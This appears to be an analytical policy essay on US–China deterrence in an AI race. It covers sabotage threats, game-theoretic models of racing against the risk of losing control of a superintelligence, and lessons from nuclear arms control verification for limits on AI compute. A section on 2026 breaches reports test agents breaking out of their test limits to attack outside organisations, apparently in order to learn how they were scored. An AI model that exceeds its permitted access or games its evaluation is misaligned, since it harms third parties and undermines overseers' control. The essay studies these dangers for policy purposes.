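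Poor visibility can lead a country to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is close to a breakthrough, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. An attack based on that mistake could start a needless conflict. The analysts might also watch the chips carefully but miss a new design that needs fewer of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many laboratories, and he notes that a spy sent to monitor a rival's progress can just as easily steal it.

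Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these errors are dangerous, but they see them as part of any race to superintelligence. They think inspections and regular talks would make the errors less likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could threaten sabotage to obtain those inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the state would need information from inspections before it could make a precise threat. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI. But its rival would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail, and an attack on those targets would be harder to present as self-defence. Whether outside monitoring can supply enough information without the rival's consent depends partly on the technical details of chips and data centres.

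Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, replace damaged equipment, or move the work elsewhere. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and progress on both sides slowed but continued. These exercises were few and their participants invented the effects of the attacks, so they are weak evidence about a real conflict.

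In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a government even if sabotage works. The government loses its project whether it halts to avoid an attack or carries on and is attacked, so if the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring milder warnings. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer or to negotiate. But this is a weaker claim than the original, because if sabotage only slows a project down, a government that wants to win can still decide to put up with the delay.

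A stronger threat would increase the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against the danger of American dominance, and might let the project continue. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better protection could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missiles as the only threat, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Arnold describes how each government might come to believe that the other was about to attack, and decide to attack first.

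Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this pressure. They argue that if one country is about to gain complete power over the others, the others will consider violence whether or not anyone has proposed a theory of deterrence. They are probably right that MAIM did not create the motive, and talks about acceptable research might prevent some mistakes. But neither point shows that the result would be stable. In the nuclear case, each side could wait out a crisis because its ability to retaliate would survive. If a government that fears a recursion waits, it loses its chance to prevent one.

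### When the winner may lose control

If a state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the consequences could fall on everyone, including that state, even if no rival decides to attack. In some cases, this danger would make restraint rational.

Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or to hold back. If neither races, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it −1. In a catastrophe, each state gets −*K*. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if a single state races and 40 percent if both do, since two projects can go wrong and competition leaves less time for safety work. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

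A state whose rival holds back can expect 0.8 − 0.2*K* from racing, because it has an 80 percent chance of winning 1 and a 20 percent chance of losing *K*. It gets 0 if it also holds back. A state whose rival races can expect −0.4*K* from racing too, because its chances of winning and losing cancel out, and −0.8 − 0.2*K* from holding back. In both cases, racing is better if *K* is below 4.

| What the two states do | Expected result for a state | If *K* = 2 | If *K* = 6 |
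|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 0.8 − 0.2*K* | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −0.8 − 0.2*K* | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Both race | −0.4*K* | −0.8 | −2.4 |

When *K* is 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −0.8 each, though each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement could help both states only if something prevented them from cheating. When *K* is 6, each state does better by holding back, even if its rival races. An agreement would then need little enforcement, because a state that cheated would make itself worse off. The dividing line is 4, so holding back is the better choice only if leaders regard the catastrophe as more than four times as bad as losing the race.

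Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less hopeful result with a similar model. Their study comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. The first country to build AGI receives a benefit *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that develops AGI at a normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Both countries will accelerate if

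(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. If *c* is larger than that gain, a normal pace on both sides becomes stable, because neither country gains by accelerating alone. But acceleration on both sides also remains stable. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a country that expects its rival to accelerate adds nothing to the danger by doing the same.

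The earlier example gives the same result if the chance of catastrophe stays at 20 percent when both states race. A state whose rival is racing then has an expected loss of 0.2*K* if it joins and 0.2*K* + 0.8 if it holds back, so it joins however terrible the catastrophe would be. If a second racer raises the chance from 20 to 30 percent, the state holds back only if *K* is above 8. Fear of losing control therefore restrains a state only if its leaders think their own project would add to the danger. They may doubt this if they consider their own engineers careful and their rival's reckless.

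Leaders may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose both governments put *K* at 10, but one believes the 20 and 40 percent estimates while the other believes 5 and 10 percent. The more confident government would race unless *K* exceeded 19. The worried one would hold back, even though it expected an average result of −2.8 from its rival's project. It would then have a strong reason to interfere, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* counts a rival's loss of control among the grounds for sabotage. It would also gain a great deal by convincing its rival that the danger was real, and providing evidence would take fewer resources than an attack.

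The same numbers help clarify the objection from Rehman and colleagues. With *K* at 2, a state that races alone can expect 0.4. If sabotage stops its project half the time and does no other harm, it can still expect 0.2, which is better than holding back. To deter it, each successful attack would have to do further harm of more than 0.4, or two-fifths of the harm from losing the race. If attacks succeed nine times in ten, further harm of 0.05 is enough. The less reliable the sabotage, the more additional punishment a rival would have to threaten to deter a state from racing.

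An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, predicts that governments will race even when they believe the risk of ruin is high, a situation it calls the "suicide region". Washington and Beijing may both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's victory more. In the example, this is possible if leaders think defeat would be about as bad as catastrophe, as they might if they equate defeat with the end of their country. With *K* at 1, and with a second racer still doubling the danger, a state would race as long as the chance of catastrophe from a single project was below 50 percent.

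The essay also claims that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction, since everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize. This does not follow, because a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the people who caused it, and in the example the racing state bears *K* in full. Ignoring the risk makes sense only if a state's own choice has no effect on it, which the essay comes close to assuming when it describes the risk as "a fixed condition of the game".

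Restraint can become harder to sustain over time. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, the countries benefit from ordinary progress, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can keep both at a normal pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint brings better steady returns than mutual acceleration. As AGI approaches, there are fewer rounds left in which to punish cheating, and once it arrives there are none. The nuclear competition had no such final round, so a state that discovered cheating in 1975 could still respond in 1976.

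### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

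These incidents are good evidence that companies can fail to keep AI agents within the limits they set, even in a test. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more advanced system could permanently escape human control. In the example, they are a reason to raise the estimated chance of an accident, but they provide little evidence about *K* because none came close to a catastrophe.

President Trump met President Xi in Washington that September, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that the country led China by at least a year and accused unnamed opponents of trying to stop American progress because of that lead. A government that accepts a channel for accidents presumably thinks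 serious accidents are possible, but it may still believe the danger is small compared with the value of its lead.

Xi put more weight on safety. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "under human control". He may think the danger is greater, but the country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader whatever it believes about safety, and the leader has an interest in sounding confident. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what either government thinks. A policy change that required a sacrifice would be better evidence, and neither government announced a halt to advanced AI development after the breaches.

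The breaches may have helped prompt the new channel, but the main evidence for this is the timing. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. So it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an attack by a company's test agents.

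By November, American officials spoke more readily about shared danger. In a speech on 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both countries expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement addresses the danger that a commander will hand a major decision to a machine, but it would not prevent a company from losing control of a system during development.

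Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its controls only days before the summit, and that the meeting ended with promises of cooperation but no major breakthrough. On this evidence, both governments accept that AI could cause serious accidents, but neither has acted as though the danger outweighs the value of being ahead.

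### How this compares with nuclear vulnerability

Cold War leaders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later tests measured the power of much larger bombs. No one had seen a war between two nuclear powers, but planners could estimate its effects from the size of the weapons and the number of people living near the targets. No one can calculate the chance that a superintelligence will escape control in a comparable way, and the 20 percent in the example is an assumption. Leaders who doubted the nuclear estimates could dispute the number of deaths, but a leader can reasonably question whether the danger from AI exists at all.

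The certainty of punishment also differs. Wildeford and Delaney write that nuclear retaliation was dependable because the victim could see the attack coming, knew who had launched it, and kept enough weapons to respond with a strike the attacker could not intercept. They find that AI sabotage lacks some of these features and that others are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation, and an anonymous attack can disable a project as well as an open one can. The attacker therefore does not need to be identified, but the attack still has to succeed, and a government has to be willing to launch it before the harm has happened.

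Loss of control is in one respect a more credible threat than nuclear retaliation. A government might decide not to retaliate after a first strike, but an uncontrolled AI system would cause harm without anyone deciding to punish the state that built it. But that harm might never occur. In the example, a state that races alone avoids catastrophe four times out of five, so an ambitious leader has much more reason to take that chance than to start a nuclear war.

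It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would be decisive. The American monopoly on the bomb was not decisive, and later leads in warheads mattered even less. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI could be different, because a state that automated research first might move so far ahead that no rival could catch up. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt this. Progress may remain gradual enough to keep the gap small, a rival may steal the leading model, and nuclear powers may be able to protect their weapons from anything the leader invents.

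Other researchers question whether the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon in which success depends on how widely a country uses AI. A July 2026 RAND analysis finds that states that reach advanced AI later could still pull ahead if they are better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. These are hypothetical scenarios, and they assume that the leader does not use its advantage to disable everyone else.

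Leaders' beliefs about this affect both reasons for restraint. If winning and losing in the example are worth only half as much, holding back becomes the better choice when *K* exceeds 2 instead of 4, so a smaller danger is enough to discourage racing. But a rival also has less reason to risk a war by attacking the project, which makes the threat behind MAIM less credible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a lead less decisive by strengthening a country's ability to withstand a rival's breakthrough. It draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In the 1960s a government could put missiles on submarines without its adversary's agreement, and much of the work of protecting power grids, communications and nuclear forces against a more advanced AI would not need a rival's agreement either.

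## How nuclear limits were checked

Both superpowers had a reason to accept limits because each was vulnerable to the other, but neither would accept them without some way to catch the other cheating. The limits they chose therefore depended largely on what they could check. SALT I capped silos and submarine launch tubes rather than warheads, which do the damage, because in 1972 each government could count the other's launchers but not its warheads.

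### Counting from outside

National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to check compliance from outside the other's territory. They work best on large objects that stay in one place. Nobody can move a missile silo, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a known shipyard before it sails. A warhead is small and sits inside the nose of a missile, so a satellite photograph of a silo looks the same whether the missile in it carries one warhead or ten.

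A 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels failed over inspections. Moscow rejected them, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare this failure with the success of SALT I. By the time of SALT, American satellites could reliably observe Soviet launchers, though not the missiles themselves. According to evidence in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States then dropped its demand for inspections, and the negotiators focused on silos and submarines instead of missiles.

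The balance of forces had changed as well as the satellites. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, but by 1972 it had roughly caught up in missiles. Better monitoring therefore explains what SALT I limited more convincingly than it explains why the agreement came in 1972. It also explains why the agreement allowed MIRVs, which added warheads without adding silos.

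### What inspectors added

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned in 1987 were harder to monitor because they were smaller and crews could drive their launchers to new positions at night. The treaty therefore required each side to declare its missiles and admit inspectors, who confirmed the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, checked that sites had closed, and made visits at short notice. Each side could also continuously monitor the gate of one of the other's production plants.

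One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked much alike from outside. If American inspectors had opened every canister leaving the plant, they would have learned far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet government would accept. Instead, American engineers designed an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the canister, which was enough to tell the missiles apart. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

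START I extended inspections to long-range forces in 1991. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two governments had first accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, where less was at stake. An annex to START I, the US Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, lists the equipment for eight kinds of visit, including inspections of suspect sites and of mobile missiles that had dispersed from their bases. The treaty's limits counted the warheads "attributed" to each missile, according to the text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation. This was the number of warheads that the rules assigned to that type of missile, regardless of how many it actually carried.

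New START replaced that rule with a count of the warheads actually on board. It was the first treaty with provisions for counting them directly, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). The two governments regularly exchanged data on their forces, including the location of each deployed missile or bomber and how many warheads it carried, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. A joint commission had to meet at least twice a year to deal with disputes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*.

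The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains how inspections changed from START I to New START. START I allowed 28 short-notice visits a year, in four types. New START allowed 18: ten "Type One" inspections, which covered deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, which did not. Each Type One visit combined a check of the declared data with a count of warheads, which would have taken two visits under START I. By then there were also fewer Russian sites to inspect. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes New START's system as cheaper and less complex than START I's.

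Eighteen visits can test only a sample of the declarations for an arsenal of hundreds of missiles. Suppose that a tenth of Russia's deployed missiles each carried one more warhead than declared. If inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one missile in fifty carried an extra warhead, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Inspections on this scale were therefore fairly good at catching widespread cheating but likely to miss a few extra warheads.

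### An inspection under New START

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure. An American team flies to an agreed point of entry in Russia, in a type of aircraft that Russia has had the chance to refuse. At least two members must speak Russian, and all of them wear civilian clothes. Russian officials examine the team's equipment, which includes measuring tapes, torches, tamper-proof seals and neutron detectors, and may impound anything they think could serve another purpose. Within four hours of landing, the team leader announces the site and type of inspection.

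The Russian side then restricts movement at the site so that nobody can drive a missile away. An escort supplies any updates to the site diagram. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the team chooses a deployed missile, reads its identifier from a spot that the escort selects, and counts the re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads down to their targets. To confirm a silo's position, the inspectors use a satellite receiver that Russia provides. If they measure a missile, the result may differ from the declared size by up to three percent.

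American inspectors cannot take their own photographs or use personal electronic devices at the site. When they have a question about an object or building, a Russian escort photographs it with a Russian camera from an agreed angle and prints copies for the inspection report. The Americans need to know how many warheads the missile carries, and most of these rules are meant to keep them from learning much else.

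### When outside monitoring is enough

To explain why governments accept some checks and refuse others, Coe and Vaynman start with a model of two states in a dispute. One might secretly arm, and the other tries to find out. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes action, such as attacking or building up its own military. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and then whether to accept the terms. If the other state accepts, it decides whether to spend money on new weapons.

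Only that last decision is hidden. The monitoring state may or may not detect the effort before it succeeds, but everyone learns of the effort as soon as it succeeds. There are no false alarms. A rejected offer or a costly action ends the game in a war or an arms race.

Under an arms control deal, the monitoring state offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other state cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal can work without inspections only if

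δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded | to be calculated |
| *k* | Cost of one period of secret arming | 0.1 |
| *W* | What the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons | |
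| *V* | What it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them | |
| *W* − *V* | What it gains if cheating succeeds | 4 |
| *S* | What the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |

The two states divide something worth 1 in every period, so a permanent peace is worth 10 when δ is 0.9. An *S* of 1 means that a tenth of that value is lost without a deal. Since the cost of secret arming alone would be only about 0.36, the example assumes that the alternative to a deal is a war or an arms race.

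The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. It equals a one-in-five chance of gaining 4, discounted because the gain comes next period, minus the cost, or 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62. The left side is what the cheating state risks. The monitoring state can offer at most *S* as a reward for restraint, and the cheating state loses it whether its effort succeeds or is detected first. With these numbers, the left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so the deal works only if τ is at least 0.44 ÷ 0.72, or about 61 percent, in each period. If a period lasts a year, the ten random inspections in the earlier example would just reach that level against cheating on a tenth of the missiles.

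The required chance of detection depends heavily on how much the cheat stands to gain and how fast it can arm.

| Gain from successful cheating (*W* − *V*) | Detection needed if λ = 0.1 | If λ = 0.2 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 percent | 36 percent | 70 percent |
| 4 | 21 percent | 61 percent | no level is enough |
| 5 | 32 percent | 86 percent | no level is enough |
| 6 | 43 percent | no level is enough | no level is enough |

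Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a hidden weapon changes the balance less when the rival openly has a hundred. Mutual vulnerability also reduced the gain from cheating, so a treaty could still rely on satellites that missed some violations.

In the cells where no level is enough, the cheater is too likely to finish its weapons before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman largely set this possibility aside. They assume that each period is short and that arming rarely succeeds within one, so they conclude that good enough monitoring can support a deal however great the temptation to cheat. This holds only if the response comes faster than the breakout. Missile submarines and silos took years to build, so the assumption fits most of what the superpowers limited.

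### How inspections can destroy a deal

If satellites and spies detect cheating only 40 percent of the time, the deal in the example fails. Inspectors might raise the figure to 70 percent and save the deal. But they may also see how well the base is guarded or which weapons do not work, and the monitoring state could use that knowledge in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Access has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal.

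Suppose a conflict destroys 1 and leaves a total of 9. Without inspections, the monitoring state would get 6 of this and the other state 3. A state that succeeded in arming would get 7, a gain of 4 as before. Now suppose inspections would shift *g* from the other state to the monitoring state in a conflict.

The inspected state can expel the inspectors and start arming openly. This would give it a one-in-five chance of 7 and a four-in-five chance of 3, which is worth about 3.7 after costs. The monitoring state can attack while it has the inspectors' information, which is worth 6 + *g*. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it, and there is only 10 to share. So if *g* is more than about 0.3, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

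When *g* is 0.2, inspections must detect cheating at least 66 percent of the time. This is slightly more than before because an attack now leaves the inspected state worse off and makes new weapons more valuable to it. Inspections with a 70 percent detection rate still support a deal. When *g* is 0.5, the deal fails even if the inspectors catch everything. More inspectors would not help, and if they learned more about the base, *g* would rise further.

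The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see. Plants that produce nuclear material are few, large and slow. But a state could quickly turn that material into a weapon at any of many military bases, so inspectors checking for this step would have to visit far more places where it keeps other secrets. A closed society also risks more from inspections than an open one, whose rivals can already learn a good deal from its newspapers. When Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both states can arm and inspect, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent an agreement.

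### Evidence from the Cold War

American and Soviet officials recognised the problem early. In 1951 the CIA advised that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It estimated what each side would learn, and expected the Soviets to learn a lot from detailed inspections of atomic research because their intelligence on it was limited. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find targets for a counterforce strike.

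Moscow's objections to inspections followed the risk to its military secrets fairly closely. In 1959 it agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect. It resisted compulsory inspections on its own territory, which were meant to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections there should be, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests. The treaties of 1972 likewise covered things that each side could check by itself. Most Cold War agreements took this form because it required no inspections and so avoided the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

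American demands for inspections were not always sincere. Washington sometimes proposed visits that it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. In the INF negotiations of the early 1980s, the United States made one such demand, for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviets refused. When a treaty became likely, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors entering factories that made stealth aircraft and radars. Some of them called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because inspectors could have demanded to see even a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA wanted to give up on-site inspections altogether. By 1987 Washington had settled for the narrower visits and the factory-gate device described earlier, although officials knew that some violations might escape them.

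Soviet thinking changed too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders outvoted him. They had come to believe that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than the country from attack.

This fits the model, but it does not settle what caused the agreement. The inspections became less intrusive at about the same time as Gorbachev, the new leader, became less worried about what the Americans might do with the information. Both changes would reduce the perceived risk of openness, and it is unclear from this case whether either would have been enough alone. Scholars who emphasise domestic politics also point to hardliners in Washington, who regularly argued that the Soviets would cheat. Coe and Vaynman answer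 that the two governments could have satisfied the hardliners with stricter monitoring if it had not reduced their security. That is a reasonable answer to critics who doubted compliance, but it does not address those who opposed limits because they wanted superiority, as some American officials did.

### Inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore had good reason to think satellites and spies were not enough. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing some inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

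Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam refused some of the inspectors' requests to protect himself. The most serious disputes were over his palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also organised his bodyguards. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders could not see this reasoning, and took his refusals as evidence that he still had the weapons.

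Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to limit what inspectors learned about its scientists and factories. An American government that wanted Saddam gone might also have found other grounds for attacking him. The case shows that a state with no banned weapons can have a strong reason to refuse inspections, so refusal is poor evidence that a state has such weapons.

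Coe and Vaynman also examine negotiations between the world wars, in which the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but did not limit armies or aircraft. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

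### Monitoring and trust

In the model, even a government that would gladly cheat does better by complying if cheating is likely enough to be caught, so the monitoring state does not have to trust its rival's intentions. It is therefore too vague to say that an arms limit would fail because competition has eroded trust. An explanation has to include something that makes compliance less attractive.

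Detection might become less likely, for example if a state moves its missiles from silos to trucks. A state that cheats successfully might gain more or finish its weapons sooner. The other state might become slower or less willing to punish a violation, so that a state caught cheating would lose less than *S*. Any of these changes can happen between governments that have never trusted each other, and friendlier relations would not necessarily correct them. A state that can no longer see its rival's missiles needs better sensors or access to the bases.

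The record of the American and Soviet treaties suggests that detection was not their weakest point. Baker finds no known major failure in the monitoring systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, and says that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered cheating would not appear in such a record. The INF Treaty still collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, so a treaty can fail even when a violation is found. After inspections under New START later stopped, American officials still saw no large breach of the limits, but they could no longer confirm the warhead count, NTI reports.

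Inspections do depend on a different kind of trust. A state that admits inspectors has to believe that its rival will not use the visit to prepare an attack, or that the visit will reveal too little to make an attack worthwhile. If worsening relations destroy that belief, the state may expel the inspectors even though it has complied with every limit. "Erosion of trust" then means precisely that the inspected state now puts *g* too high.

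### When a third rival sees the data

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data. China was never a party to the treaty. A third rival that obtained that data could use it against the inspected state without having accepted any limits or revealed anything in return.

Coe and Vaynman model only two states, but their example can be extended to show how a small loss to a third state could break a deal. With *g* at 0.2, the monitoring state could get 6.2 by attacking, and the inspected state could get about 3.7 by expelling the inspectors. A deal worth 10 is just enough to satisfy both, since they need about 9.9 in total. If the findings also reached a third state, they might weaken the inspected state's position against it by 0.2, a loss the inspected state could avoid by keeping inspectors out. That would leave only 9.8 to share, so the agreement would fail even though neither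 of the original two states had become more hostile or more likely to cheat.

Governments have worried before about who else might learn from inspections. In the early 1930s, British ministers feared that inspections would show France, which relied on a British guarantee, how poorly prepared Britain was to honour it. When American officials discussed inspections for a chemical weapons treaty in 1984, several agencies objected to a rule that would give the Soviet Union "or any other state" access to sensitive sites, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite. In Iraq, the inspectors worked for the United Nations, but some of what they learned was useful to the CIA.

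The damage would depend on what the third state already knew. Any country with good satellites can see silos, so it would learn little from a list of their locations. It could learn a great deal from figures on how many missiles were out of service, especially if its own intelligence was poor. If the third state joined the treaty, it would at least have to open its own bases in return. But each of the three would then be exposed to two rivals that might share what they learned, and the states would have to negotiate inspections in six directions instead of two.

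One solution would be a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but each state would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no rival had infiltrated them, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. Equipment can partly serve the same purpose. The X-ray device at the Soviet factory gate showed whether each missile was an SS-20, and a third government that saw the result would have learned little else. Limits that each state can check with its own satellites avoid the trade-off altogether, because no one has to hand over data.

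## What could be counted and checked in AI

A limit on AI would be easiest to check if it applied to something like missile silos, which a rival can count by satellite while learning little else. Most proposals would limit compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips or total operations. How well a compute limit would work depends on how much compute a rival could observe from outside and what else its inspectors would learn on site.

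### Distinguishability and integration

Most weapons share technology with civilian goods, yet states have limited some of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain why states have limited some weapons and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high if the military version looks different, comes from different production lines, operates from different places, and takes a long time to convert from the civilian version. If it is low, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so its rival has to monitor it much more closely.

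Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a limit on armed drones might visit a civilian drone factory, where they could learn how fast the inspected country could replace its other drones in a war, or copy a power system for their own country's industry. High integration therefore makes inspections more dangerous to accept, even when low distinguishability between military and civilian uses makes them more necessary.

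Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies this way. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. States reached agreements and could choose how to check them. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, checked from outside or through restricted inspections. |
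| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear material and chemical agents. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

Long-range missiles were once harder to limit. When the missile freeze of 1964 failed, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them, so American intelligence could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites, a different emphasis from Vaynman's earlier explanation with Coe. Better satellites and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets would both have made silos easier to count.

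Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify. The first ones had narrow purposes that American analysts could usually identify, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the United States could find no acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments twice agreed to limit missiles during that period.

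Chemical weapons agents are hard to tell from industrial chemicals. Only specialised military units handle the weapons, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the armed forces, but the civilian chemical industry is widespread. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, though chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. This worry can also prevent inspections altogether. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information.

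Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group, which they call the "dead zone". A rival would need deep access to a system's code to tell whether it is military, and that code might also reveal a great deal about other weapons and commercial products.

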